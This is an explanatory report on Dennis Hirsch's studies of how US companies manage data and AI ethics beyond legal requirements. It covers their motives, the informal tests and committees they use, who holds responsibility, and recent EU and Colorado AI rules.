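# Dennis Hirsch on how companies organize AI ethics

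## What did Hirsch and his colleagues study, and how?

Dennis Hirsch, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, directs its Program on Data and Governance. He has led two studies of what companies do to keep their own use of artificial intelligence ethical. *Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which combined 23 interviews (2017 to 2019) with a survey of companies (November 2019 to January 2020). *Responsible AI Management* (Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz) reports the second, a 2023 survey with 75 respondents at US companies.

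When the first study began, much had already been written about the ethics of AI. Some authors proposed principles. One review that the book cites counted 84 sets, with recurring themes such as transparency, justice and privacy. Others, mostly legal scholars, wanted to change the law, for example by applying the procedural fairness of the courts to decisions made by algorithms, or by requiring companies that hold personal data to put their users' interests first. Little of this work described what companies were doing. Researchers had studied corporate privacy departments but were only starting to study AI governance. Even in their report on the 2023 survey, Hirsch and his co-authors could list only five other empirical studies.

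The book opens with a case that shows why principles alone give managers little guidance. CompuCredit, which issued credit cards to people with poor credit, found that customers who defaulted had used their cards unusually often at pawn shops, massage parlors and marriage counselors. It then halved the credit limits of current customers who did the same. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action over how CompuCredit had described its scoring model, but the scoring itself broke no law. A principle of doing good does not settle whether the policy was right, because the policy could both help and harm people. Fewer defaults let the company lend to more people, but people who expect to lose credit may stay away from counseling.

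The team set out to ask companies at the forefront what risks they saw in their use of data and AI, why they addressed those risks when the law did not yet require it, and how they did so.

### Doing more than the law requires

The companies called this work "data ethics." The first study defines data ethics management as the ways a company decides how far to go beyond the legal minimum in limiting harm from its data and AI, and how it tries to reach that goal. By 2023 most companies used the 2023 survey's term, responsible AI management (RAIM), to mean much the same thing.

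Moral philosophy plays almost no part in the definition. In a short essay for an industry think tank, Hirsch wrote that for these companies data ethics means going beyond legal requirements to reduce risk to people, not following one ethical theory or another. In *Data Ethics*, an article for risk managers, Hirsch (2019) more bluntly called it "risk management for the algorithmic economy." The definition makes data ethics easy to recognize, because one can check whether a company does more than the law requires. It does not address whether the company does enough, or does the right things.

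Why was obeying privacy law not enough? Privacy law in the United States relies heavily on notice and consent. A company tells people what it will collect and why, they agree, and it keeps to the stated purpose. Interviewees thought that predictive analytics, in which software finds patterns in large data sets and uses them to infer or forecast things about individuals, undermined this arrangement in several ways:

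- People cannot know what they are giving away. The retailer Target inferred from purchase records which customers were probably pregnant and sent them baby coupons. Those customers had shared their shopping history, and had no reason to think they were sharing a pregnancy.
- Often the company does not know either. It assembles the data first and looks for patterns later, so at the moment of collection it can only ask for consent to more or less everything.
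- The company doing the analysis may stand several steps away from whoever collected the data, with no practical way to go back and ask.
- US privacy law covered some sectors and left others, such as social media and data brokers, lightly regulated. It also applied mainly to data that identify a person, and a company can build a predictive model from data without names.

Also, many of these harms are not about privacy. If a hiring tool learns from past résumés to prefer men, an applicant's consent to the processing does not correct that bias. Most survey respondents said that the law either did not address the risks of analytics or addressed them ambiguously. They rated discrimination as the risk the law covered most clearly, but more than 40% found even that coverage ambiguous. These are the opinions of people who work with the rules, not a legal analysis, but they explain why such people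 felt they had to look elsewhere for guidance.

When a company can't rely on consent, it has to judge for itself whether a use of data is acceptable by asking whom it might hurt. In the first study, most companies did this largely by intuition. Hirsch and colleagues compare this with an old debate among privacy scholars over whether the law should give people control over their data or restrict harmful uses of it. Some companies had begun moving toward restricting harmful uses before the law required it.

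### The social license to operate

The team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop a theory from their data rather than start with one and test it. They moved back and forth between the interviews and possible explanations for why companies behave this way. The best fit came from research on the "social license to operate," the public acceptance that a company needs, beyond legal permission, to carry on its business.

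The idea comes from research on polluting industries, a subject Hirsch knew. His Moritz College of Law faculty page lists a co-written textbook on environmental law and a 2006 article on what privacy regulation can learn from it. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On average, the mills discharged only 37% of the water pollution that their permits allowed. Managers at one mill said they feared a bad reputation with the public and the media more than legal penalties. Another manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." Gunningham and his co-authors describe three licenses that a firm must hold at once: legal, social and economic. The economic license limits what a firm can do, because investors and customers will tolerate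 only so much spending on measures that do not pay.

The parallel with AI is plausible, with two reservations. Neighbors can see and smell a pulp mill, but most of the choices companies make about analytics never become public, as the book points out, and a social license can only constrain a company when people find out what it is doing. The pulp-mill researchers could also compare what managers told them with pollution measurements from most of their sites. Hirsch's team had no comparable data, so the social license explains the motives managers described, but how much harm their efforts prevented remains unknown.

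### Six motives

Interviewees gave six kinds of reason for spending money on data ethics when they did not have to.

Companies often cited concern about their reputation with consumers, regulators and the business customers who entrusted data to them. One attorney would tell clients that a plan was perfectly legal but likely to earn them "a really crappy New York Times article." Much of this concern stemmed from the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to infer voters' personality types and target them with advertising.

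Companies also acted because they expected regulation. Some hoped to prevent it by behaving well, some hoped to shape it, and others wanted to be ready for it before their competitors were. In the survey, almost 70% of respondents expected new state rules on big data analytics within five years, and almost 50% expected federal ones.

Companies also had to consider their data scientists, who were scarce and could leave an employer whose projects offended them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon drone-imagery program, and Google later announced that it would withdraw.

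The fourth reason is that some companies wanted limits on analytics so that they could use analytics more. A consultant used the term "reticence risk" for what happens when a company has no procedure for deciding whether a use of data is acceptable. The consultant said that everyone has an opinion, the cautious voices win, and the company gets perhaps 30% or 40% of the value it could have had.

A surprisingly large number of interviewees also cited competitive advantage, saying that customers prefer companies they trust and that asking ethical questions improves the product. Hirsch and his colleagues don't conclude from these reports that data ethics work makes a company more successful, because data ethics managers have an interest in believing that it does. The last motive was the company's own values, which several interviewees felt strongly about. The same caution seems warranted there,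 since these were employees describing their employers.

The authors do not rank the six, though they conclude that companies act mostly for strategic reasons. Their survey offers a partial check on the interviews. Among companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage over data ethics, more than 75% had a policy for managing the risks of big data, compared with 40% in industries that had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and with about thirty respondents split into two groups, a handful of companies could produce it. About half of the respondents dated the media pressure on their industry to 2015–2019, and almost three quarters of those companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019, so it is hard to tell whether the pressure led to the policies or the reverse.

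One interviewee argued that business customers scrutinize a supplier's data practices far more closely than consumers do, which should make firms that sell to businesses especially careful. In the survey, however, those firms were less likely to have a policy than firms that sold to consumers, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five).

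### Who answered, and what the answers can support

To find interviewees, the team started with people they knew to be prominent in the field and asked each to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. This is a sensible way to reach senior managers, who rarely answer strangers, but it favors people who know one another and take the subject seriously. The interviews took place between September 2017 and March 2019, all but one by telephone, and lasted 75 minutes on average. Fourteen of the 23 interviewees worked for companies that used analytics, and the other nine advised such companies as lawyers, consultants or think-tank staff.

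The researchers then surveyed a convenience sample, meaning the respondents they could reach. Five trade associations and think tanks concerned with data and privacy passed the questionnaire to 246 member companies. Fifty-one responded, and 24 answered every question. The book's survey results come from a core sample of 31, the respondents who answered the question about their company's policies. About 30% of these companies had more than 40,000 employees, and information technology firms were the largest group, at 42%.

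The 2023 survey was sent out much more widely than the first. Between February and July 2023, the International Association of Privacy Professionals emailed it to 35,000 US readers of its daily newsletter. Three organizations that had sent the first survey to their members did the same with this one, and the researchers posted it in LinkedIn groups and sent more than a hundred personal emails. To take part, people had to work for a company that was based mainly in the United States and used AI, know about its responsible AI activities, and feel able to put a value on them. The survey drew 75 usable responses, a tiny yield even though many of the newsletter's readers would not have qualified.

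| | First study: interviews | First study: survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2017 to March 2019 | November 2019 to January 2020 | February to July 2023 |
| Recruitment | Researchers' contacts, then referrals | Five trade associations and think tanks | Privacy organizations, LinkedIn, direct email |
| Responses | 23 people, 14 of them company employees | 51 from 246 companies; 24 complete; core sample of 31 | 75 complete or nearly complete |

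Nearly 80% of the 2023 respondents came from companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 44.6% came from information technology. A privacy governance survey that drew on a similar pool of people had only 13% from technology and telecommunications. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the response may have been low because busy people didn't have 20 to 25 minutes to spare, or because few companies had a program worth describing, but they have no data to decide between these explanations. Hirsch later leaned toward the second in an Ohio State news story, *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024), and said that a broader look at American businesses would give a less optimistic picture. He also noted that the survey came just before the broad use of tools like ChatGPT, so practice may have changed since.

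Both studies, then, probably show companies in a better light than a random sample would. Both also depend on what managers said about their own programs. In the first study, Hirsch and his colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed and surveyed senior people and had no way to check whether a policy changed engineers' daily work. They describe their subject as the state of the art and say they did not evaluate the practices or identify the best ones. The two surveys also can't establish a trend, because the 2023 team drew a new sample and wrote a new questionnaire. A higher figure in the later survey may reflect who answered it.

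Companies paid for part of this work. The first study was funded by a gift from Facebook (now Meta), a grant from the Risk Institute at Ohio State's business school, and Hirsch's own program. Cisco, the networking company, funded the 2023 survey through an unrestricted gift. The book still uses Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal as its recurring example of what can go wrong. But researchers who rely on industry for interviews, mailing lists and money have some reason to stay on good terms with it, and the ties have since become closer. Hirsch now directs a research center on responsible AI, set up with a National Science Foundation grant awarded in August 2025. The foundation covers the center's administrative costs, while member companies and agencies fund the research, according to a university notice by Smith and Barnett (2026). The members vote on which projects to support, and the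 Moritz College of Law's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* page lists Meta and Cisco among them.

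## How do companies decide which uses of AI are acceptable?

Of the 14 interviewees who worked for companies that used analytics, 11 described informal benchmarks when they explained how their companies made decisions. These benchmarks were intuitive tests of whether a use of data is acceptable. Only the other three mentioned formal principles, although the team had expected companies to judge their projects against published principles of AI ethics.

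A privacy professional at a leading technology company told Hirsch and colleagues about an "ear test," in which the company's attorneys listened to a proposal and asked whether it sounded right legally, ethically and commercially. Only proposals that passed went on to a full review board. The same interviewee would ask engineers whether a grandmother who had let the company collect her data would have expected them to use it that way. Another interviewee asked whether a project was "creepy," an undefined word that everyone was supposed to understand. At a pharmaceutical company, people imagined spending an hour explaining to an individual exactly what they planned to do. If there was any chance that this person would object, the general rule was not to go ahead.

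The authors see two ideas behind these tests. One is to stay within what customers, regulators and other important groups expect. The other is the Golden Rule, treating people as you would want them to treat you. The two can give different answers when, for example, a manager who would happily share location data with an app is designing one for people who would not.

The managers' training may help explain why they worked this way. Of the 22 survey respondents who answered a question about it, 12 had law degrees. Only one had a degree in ethics, and only six had received any ethics training from outside their company.

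### The credit card case

The authors return to the CompuCredit case at the end of their book, and it is useful for comparing the methods. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company's scoring model penalized customers for taking cash advances and for paying pawnshops, massage parlors, marriage counselors, personal counselors, direct marketers, tire repair shops, bars and pool halls. CompuCredit sometimes cut a customer's credit limit below what the customer already owed, then charged a fee for being over the limit.

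Hirsch and his colleagues write that CompuCredit cut credit limits in half. The FTC did not specify the size of these cuts. In its complaint, "half" refers to the share of the credit line that the company withheld from new cardholders until the fourth month.

The FTC sued over deception, because CompuCredit had advertised the card for uses such as cash advances without adequately disclosing that those uses could lower a customer's limit. From early 2005 at least one version of the offer mentioned "behavior scoring," but in dense small print that the FTC considered inadequate. In December 2008 the FTC (2008) announced a settlement worth at least $114 million to consumers, which also covered other allegations, such as hidden fees. A clear warning would probably have met the FTC's objection to the scoring, but it would not have settled whether a lender should cut someone's credit for seeing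 a marriage counselor at all, which is the question that interests Hirsch and his colleagues.

### What principles can settle

A manager can't settle this question with a list of principles. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, can support either answer. It can also conflict with justice, because even if the cut saves the customer from a default, it seems unfair to penalize someone for trying to save a marriage. The principles cover things that matter here, but they don't specify how much weight to give each one.

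Two of the three companies with formal principles ran into this problem. A privacy manager drafting a code of data ethics at a large health care company thought that asking whether something "feels right" was not good enough. The manager started from four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice) but expected them to mean little to a data scientist, so turned them into questions. Respect for autonomy meant empathizing with the people in the data. For example, an analyst studying the length of hospital stays should think about how a shorter stay would affect the patients. One of the resulting questions was whether analysts felt right about what they were doing, which is again an informal benchmark. The manager also worried that philosophical debate would lead to "analysis paralysis."

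The second company, a Silicon Valley technology firm, had promised never to support work that represses speech. It was unclear whether helping European police investigate hate speech, which is a crime in some countries, would break that promise. The company and its advisers tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions, but gave up when the list reached 34 pages. The interviewee concluded that they could not capture everything in advance.

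Some principles are vaguer than others. Hirsch and his colleagues distinguish moral frameworks, such as the Montreal Declaration with its commitments to well-being and solidarity, from practical ones, such as Google's objectives for AI, which include testing for safety and avoiding unfair bias. Practical frameworks are easier to implement, but they omit moral commitments that might lead a company to do more. If CompuCredit had had a principle against unfair bias, someone would at least have had the job of checking whether the cuts fell more heavily on customers of one race or sex.

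Principles helped the companies in other ways. One interviewee valued them most for getting people to notice issues, since a product team whose job is to increase engagement might otherwise think about nothing else. Principles can also set aspirations for employees and show the public that a company takes AI ethics seriously.

Some companies also had "no go" rules, which ban a specific practice. One retailer refused to accept data on customers' ethnicity from outside suppliers. Several companies that collected personal data for marketing would not sell it to others who might use it for something else, and some sold data to businesses but not to the government. These rules are far narrower than a principle like autonomy, which is probably why they work. A card issuer could adopt a rule against considering payments to marriage counselors in its credit decisions, but it would still have to decide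 whether to consider payments to pawnshops and tire repair shops.

Later research also found a gap between having principles and acting on them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners and concluded that many companies had released principles but relatively few had made meaningful institutional changes. In the 2023 survey, Hirsch and colleagues found that 59% of respondents' companies had AI ethics principles, yet 63% of respondents described how their company made ethical judgment calls as "ad hoc." Respondents could choose only "ad hoc" or "systematic," so some of the 63% may work at companies that make these decisions quite carefully.

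### Can managers guess what the public will accept?

There is a good argument for the informal benchmarks. Most of these companies wanted to protect their reputations and avoid provoking regulators, so it made sense to ask directly what would upset people. Anyone can apply such a test from experience, without training or a long meeting. An ethics lead at a large technology company liked to ask employees "what if" questions about who a project might fail, and never told them the questions were about ethics.

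Hirsch and colleagues object that gut feelings are hard to teach and apply consistently, and that public expectations keep changing. They base this on reasoning and did not test it by giving several managers the same case and comparing their answers. But the CompuCredit case suggests that the objection is right.

The authors suppose that a manager at CompuCredit might have imagined a disapproving grandmother, or disliked the idea of receiving the same treatment, and dropped the policy. That would probably have kept the company in line with public opinion. But CompuCredit's general counsel saw nothing odd in the practice. According to the blog Hitched (2008), he told BusinessWeek that every use of a card involves a new decision to lend, and that such scoring models were "commonplace across the industry." People who spend their careers in consumer lending may well find the policy ordinary,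 and they are the people a lender would ask.

The answer could also vary by merchant. A manager who recoils at penalizing customers for marriage counseling may not mind penalizing them for visiting massage parlors. The reason could be that the second policy does less harm, or that the manager disapproves of those customers. A gut feeling doesn't come with an explanation, so colleagues can't easily check it.

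Companies also have to test their AI systems, because some harms cannot be detected from a description of the project. In *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?*, a 2023 essay for The Conversation, Hirsch and the philosopher Piers Turner, one of the book's co-authors, recall a tool that Amazon built to find job applicants similar to its past hires. Most of Amazon's employees were men, and the tool learned to reject women, even though its purpose sounded sensible.

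Intuition therefore seems better for flagging problems than for approving proposals. The company with the ear test used it partly this way, because proposals that sounded fine still had to go to the review board. But proposals that sounded bad never reached the board, and some of them may have been worth doing.

### Weighing benefits against risks

A few managers and consultants in the first study treated data ethics openly as risk management, and used what this field calls a benefit-risk assessment. The book compares their approach to a method that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded largely by companies, published in 2014. It has four steps, and a card issuer could apply them like this:

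1. *List the benefits.* Fewer defaults mean lower losses for the company, which can then offer more cards at lower rates to people who would otherwise get no credit. Some customers avoid a debt they could not repay.
2. *List the risks to everyone affected.* The model will misjudge some customers, who lose credit they need and may never learn why. Couples may avoid counseling, which affects their children as well. The cuts may fall mostly on one racial group.
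3. *Look for safeguards.* The company could tell customers how the scoring works, let them challenge a decision, audit the results for bias, and never set a limit below an existing balance.
4. *Weigh the benefits against the risks that remain.* If the remaining risks are greater, the company drops the project.

The interviewees particularly stressed the second step. A manager who thinks only about legal compliance may never consider a cardholder's children, who have no contract with the company and no obvious claim against it.

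The fourth step is the hardest. One interviewee described it as arithmetic, in which the company reduces the risks to account for its safeguards, then subtracts what remains from the benefits to get a net score. A lender can estimate the money it saves on defaults, but it has no comparable figure for a marriage that fails because the couple avoided counseling. The gains and losses also go to different people. Future borrowers may get cheaper credit because someone else lost theirs, and a single score doesn't show this. The company still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. The authors acknowledge that it must fall back on principles, public expectations, the Golden Rule or a feeling to make that decision.

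Even so, an assessment can narrow the remaining question. CompuCredit could have tested how well its model predicted defaults without the counseling payments. If the predictions were nearly as good, the company could have dropped the payments from the model and avoided the dilemma. If they were much worse, the dilemma would remain, but the company would know how much accuracy it would lose by dropping them.

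Hirsch and Turner also recommend algorithmic impact assessments, a similar type of review that companies carry out before using a system. They borrow the idea from environmental and privacy regulation. When they wrote in May 2023, members of Congress had introduced bills to require such assessments for AI used in lending and other areas.

### Checklists

Some companies were starting to write checklists for their data scientists. The health care company was preparing a short set of questions for analytics teams to consider before they received any data. None of the companies could share a finished checklist, so Hirsch and colleagues turn to one that Madaio and colleagues (2020) developed at Microsoft Research. Those researchers interviewed 14 practitioners and then designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI systems.

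The document is almost six pages long and covers six stages of a product's development, from the first idea to revisions after launch. Teams work out whom the system might affect and how it could treat them unfairly, ask a varied group of people for their views, and change the design where they can. If they can't remove a harm, they write down why and consider whether to continue.

The practitioners saw a danger that employees would tick the boxes without thinking about the questions, and they thought a checklist worked best as a way to start a conversation. A compliance officer quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* described a company that instead had "just a checklist." It had no structured training or audits, and nobody independent verified the answers.

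At CompuCredit, a form with a question about who else the policy might affect could have led an employee to think of spouses and children. But the employee could also have just written "cardholders". Even a team that filled in the form carefully would still have needed a way to decide whether the policy was acceptable.

### Building policy from past decisions

Hirsch and his colleagues propose company policy as a middle layer between broad principles and individual judgments. Senior managers can write this policy themselves. It can also build up from past decisions, as common law does, if the company records how it resolved each hard case and consults the record when a similar one comes up.

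The pharmaceutical company already worked this way. Employees who wanted to start a project first consulted the company's rules on data. If the rules were unclear, they asked a trained member of staff, and the answer became part of the rules. "It's like case law," the interviewee said. The health care company also kept its decisions as precedents, partly to save time on later reviews. At the technology company that had abandoned its 34 pages of questions, the interviewee doubted that anyone recorded the reasoning behind difficult decisions. Staff turnover was so high that the interviewee, after less than ten years, was one of the more senior people there, and the company had to keep starting again.

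Hirsch and his coauthors suggest that older, heavily regulated industries already had systems for recording decisions and could extend them to data ethics, while young technology companies had to build them. This is plausible, but the contrast is based on three interviewees.

Precedents supplement intuition. At the pharmaceutical company that kept "case law", people also imagined explaining a project to an individual for an hour, and the interviewee mentioned colleagues who used a grandmother test. The company kept a record so that the next employee with a similar question would get a similar answer.

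Whether a precedent would have helped with marriage counseling depends on the reason recorded for it. Suppose a card issuer had once decided not to lower customers' credit limits for paying psychologists. If it had recorded its reason as "customers should not lose credit for seeking help," that reason would also apply to people who see marriage counselors, though not to those who visit pawnshops. If the recorded reason was that payments to psychologists did not predict default, the precedent would not help, because payments to marriage counselors apparently did. A company therefore needs to record its reasons as well as its decisions. It also needs a way to overturn bad precedents. If the issuer had first approved such cuts because everyone in the industry made them, later staff would have repeated the mistake more consistently.

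By 2023, 53% of respondents to the later survey by Hirsch and colleagues said their companies had internal policies on responsible AI for frontline data scientists. The 14 activities the survey covered did not include keeping precedents, so the results don't show how many of those policies came from earlier cases.

Hirsch and Turner have since put more weight on how companies decide. They argue that a company should find out how its AI affects people, ask a wide range of them for their views, and accept that some of its decisions will be imperfect. It should take principles seriously but not expect a simple set of them to produce correct answers. In the Center for Ethics and Human Values' *CEHV Director Co-Authors Article on Ethical AI and Business Ethics* (2023), Turner adds that data ethics professionals often wanted principles that would tell them exactly how to do the right thing, but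 that no such guidelines exist. Hirsch has also written a *Guide to Responsible AI Management* for managers who are starting a program. In its notice for a launch event, *Responsible AI Management & CRAIG Webinar* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum described the guide as covering structures, processes and culture.

A company can consult widely, deliberate carefully and still approve something harmful, especially when it profits from the result. Hirsch and Turner do not think good procedure is enough in the long run. They expect that laws will have to set substantive standards, and hope that companies' experience with hard cases will help legislators write them. A law against using counseling payments in credit decisions, for example, would also bind lenders that had never thought about the question.

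## Who is responsible for AI ethics, and where do they sit in the company?

Most of the companies interviewed for the first study gave responsibility for data ethics to a chief privacy officer or another privacy manager. Hirsch and his colleagues think the companies did so "more by default than by design." For years privacy had been the main worry about personal data, so employees who felt uneasy about a new use of data took their concerns to the privacy team, even when the problem was bias or manipulation. One privacy manager said the team had become the company's "de facto ethics team."

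Other companies chose the legal department. One interviewee said that lawyers already checked uses of data throughout the company, so they could spot problems anywhere in it. Another welcomed their department's move from compliance to legal. Compliance staff mostly apply fixed rules, and this interviewee didn't want employees to treat ethics as a box to check. Lawyers have more practice at judging risks when the answer is uncertain. At one company, the strategy office saw the need for a data ethics function and created it, though legal, privacy and compliance had not pushed for one.

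The survey asked who had primary responsibility for the ethical risks of big data analytics. The book gives only percentages. The counts in the last column assume 28 respondents, a number that fits those percentages.

| Primary responsibility | Share | Companies (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer or similar | 32.1% | 9 |
| Legal or compliance executive or manager | 32.1% | 9 |
| Data ethics officer or similar | 14.3% | 4 |
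| No one in particular | 10.7% | 3 |
| Other high-level officer, such as a chief data officer | 3.6% | 1 |
| Other | 7.1% | 2 |

In the survey, more than half of the people in charge of AI ethics had a legal or compliance background. The survey put the two in one category, so it can't show whether many companies shared the preference for lawyers over compliance staff.

Which office a company puts in charge of AI ethics probably affects which problems it notices. A privacy team sees the projects that use personal data, but engineers who build a model from data without names may see no reason to consult that team.

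### The data ethics officer

While the interviews were under way, a few companies created the position of chief data ethics officer. In the survey, 17.2% of companies had one, while 89.7% had a chief privacy officer. Some companies combined the two jobs, and one gave the role to a group.

As Hirsch and his colleagues describe it, the new job of data ethics officer is broader than that of privacy officer. A privacy officer deals mainly with data that identify a person and the laws that protect them. A data ethics officer is responsible for any data about people that could be used to harm them, and has to consider harms such as bias, manipulation and the loss of jobs. At CompuCredit, a privacy officer might have asked whether the company was allowed to analyze its cardholders' purchases, while a data ethics officer would also have had to ask whether it should cut someone's credit for paying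 a marriage counselor.

One officer recalled the CEO saying, "I want compliance out of your title." The officer found that business units had only wanted to get their projects past the privacy review, but listened more closely once the conversation was about customer trust.

However, a new title can describe work the company was already doing. Another interviewee had changed titles a few weeks before the interview, but had already been describing the company's program as ethical data use for about five years. A count of data ethics officers therefore misses companies where a privacy officer does much the same job.

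Some companies also hired philosophers with doctorates. One interviewee's team debated whether the company should offer encrypted communications that the government could not read. The interviewee said the lawyers looked at the legal implications and the engineers wanted something that worked fast. The philosophers got both groups to think about what governments are for and what would happen if governments could not access people's communications.

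### Data ethics committees

Some companies set up a data ethics committee to write policy and consider the hardest cases. The idea comes partly from universities, where institutional review boards check research on human subjects before it starts. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies create similar boards for their research on consumers. One interviewee had the university model in mind when designing a company's review process.

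Committee members usually came from the legal, privacy, security, communications, data analytics and engineering departments, and from the business unit whose project was under review. Some committees included people from government affairs or corporate social responsibility. They might also consult senior executives, including the CEO.

These committees generally worked by consensus, so a difficult project could not go ahead until every member agreed. One interviewee did not want members to vote at all. Members would talk and keep changing the project until everyone was comfortable, which the interviewee said "always happens." Hirsch and his colleagues report that other committees used majority rule, but don't describe one.

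Unlike a majority vote, consensus lets a single doubtful member hold up a project that everyone else likes. But if a committee always reaches agreement in the end, it probably changes projects far more often than it stops them. A member who still objects after several rounds of changes may also feel pressure to give in.

Companies also differed in how much power they gave their committees. Some committees could cancel a project or contract, while others could only make recommendations to the business unit, which often had revenue at stake and was free to ignore them.

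The book's public example of a committee with a veto is Microsoft's AETHER, short for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. It vetoed major sales contracts on ethical grounds and put significant limits on others. The book cites a 2018 article in the technology news site GeekWire, which reported remarks by Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher. Giving up revenue is better evidence of a committee's influence than its formal powers would be, but this is still the company's own account.

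The authors recommend that a committee report to someone senior enough for its judgments to be taken seriously, though this is advice rather than a finding. They also suggest that a company decide what would count as success, such as more ethical products or fewer incidents that damage its reputation. If a company counts only damaging incidents, its committee has less reason to worry about harms that are unlikely to become public.

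A third of survey respondents (33.3%) said that a committee, advisory board or other specialized body formally reviewed ethical risks at their company. The percentages in the survey table suggest that 27 people answered, so this would be about nine companies. Some of these companies may not have had a data ethics committee, because the answer also covered bodies such as institutional review boards. Another 40.7% said their company had only an informal review or no process.

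### Outside advisers

Because a committee of employees may overlook things that would trouble people outside the company, some companies consulted privacy advocates, academics, former regulators and people from other businesses. One had a standing board that met regularly and kept in touch by email. Others brought in experts only when a project raised questions their staff could not answer.

These advisers could also tell managers what the public expected, so that managers didn't have to guess. One company with a search engine was considering letting users choose to share all their searches on Facebook. It asked a panel of consumers whether to offer the option, and the panel unanimously said no, because people would not foresee how their searches might be used against them.

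When others in the company resisted, ethics staff could also point to credible outside experts who agreed with their analysis. "We needed backup," one leader told Hirsch and his colleagues.

The standing board's members had signed nondisclosure agreements, so the company could show them unreleased technology. But such agreements make it hard for advisers to warn the public if the company ignores their advice. The board can therefore help managers anticipate public reaction, but it does little to make the company accountable to the public.

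Only 11.1% of survey respondents said their company had an external advisory committee, which would be about three companies. The choice of members can also cause a committee to fail. In 2019 Google appointed a polarizing figure to an outside council on AI ethics, then disbanded the council a week after creating it because of the hostile reaction.

### Who has the job now?

Ohio State University's *Responsible AI Management Report*, a summary of the 2023 survey, reports that 60% of companies had assigned the work to a specific person or people. Of these, 59.5% had chosen someone with expertise in privacy. Privacy organizations distributed the questionnaire, which may have raised that figure.

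Many companies divided the work. Respondents could name more than one job title, and 41.7% named senior management, 38.9% named data scientists, and 27.8% named a data ethics, AI ethics or responsible AI officer. Hirsch and his co-authors concluded that more than a quarter of the companies had created such an officer position. However, the percentages fit a total of 36 respondents, which suggests that the question was answered only by those whose companies had assigned the work to someone. If so, about ten of the 75 respondents reported such an officer, and the position may have been no more common than in the first study.

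Internal committees were more common in the 2023 survey, at 56%, though the two surveys can't establish a trend. External advisory boards were still rare, at 13%.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) later surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, produced with the AI governance software company Credo AI, found that 77% of organizations were working on AI governance, and that half of AI governance professionals belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Hirsch's interviewees wanted to keep these offices apart, but the figure combines them, so it doesn't show whether companies now prefer one of them. The report concludes that there is no clear best practice for where to put the people responsible.

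Privacy staff have taken on much of the work. According to IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, 68% of privacy professionals now have AI governance responsibilities, though many of them may be helping with work that another office leads. In May 2026 Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, told the trade publication AdExchanger, "There isn't a consistent model yet."

Privacy plays a large role partly because its procedures are easy to extend. Companies often add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments, as the IAPP report describes. This saves them from building a new process, but projects that don't require a privacy assessment may escape review.

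### Strategy or compliance?

Hirsch and his colleagues argue that data ethics is becoming a strategic function. They compare the traditional privacy officer to an internal cop whose approval business units needed to proceed. They see data ethics as closer to customer relations or quality control, because its purpose is to build trust in the company.

Their evidence for this comes mainly from a few interviewees, including people whose own jobs had grown from privacy into data ethics and who therefore had reason to describe the new role as more important. In most of the companies surveyed, privacy, legal or compliance staff still had primary responsibility. The 2023 survey provides mixed evidence. The most common activity it found, at 94%, was tracking laws and policies that could affect the company's use of AI, as one would expect of a compliance department. But respondents thought their programs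 did slightly more to improve products than to reduce legal risk.

According to the IAPP report, by 2024 many organizations were using AI governance both to build compliance programs and to steer AI toward strategic aims, which ranged from becoming more competitive to reducing headcount. A strategic function can therefore have aims unrelated to preventing harm, and moving ethics staff closer to strategy could make it harder for them to oppose a profitable project.

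The claim also dates from when few laws dealt with AI directly. Because data ethics means going beyond the law, a company's voluntary work becomes compliance once a new law requires it, even if the same people keep doing it in the same way.

The European Union's AI Act will have this effect, but later than planned. It sets duties for high-risk AI, which covers certain listed uses and AI built into regulated products. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were not ready. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the listed uses are otherwise unchanged on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Raposo (2026),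 who thinks the act demands too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Companies have more time to prepare, but they will still have to carry out practices such as risk assessment in a form they can show a regulator.

Colorado, by contrast, has dropped an act that would have reached far into company management. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies using high-risk AI would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law would have presumed that they had done so if, among other things, they ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the act's enforcement on April 27, 2026. The legislature replaced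 it in May, before it had taken effect.

The replacement requires much less internal management. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it applies from January 1, 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending. Companies must tell people when they use the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026, when the attorney general's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations," according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the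 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce.

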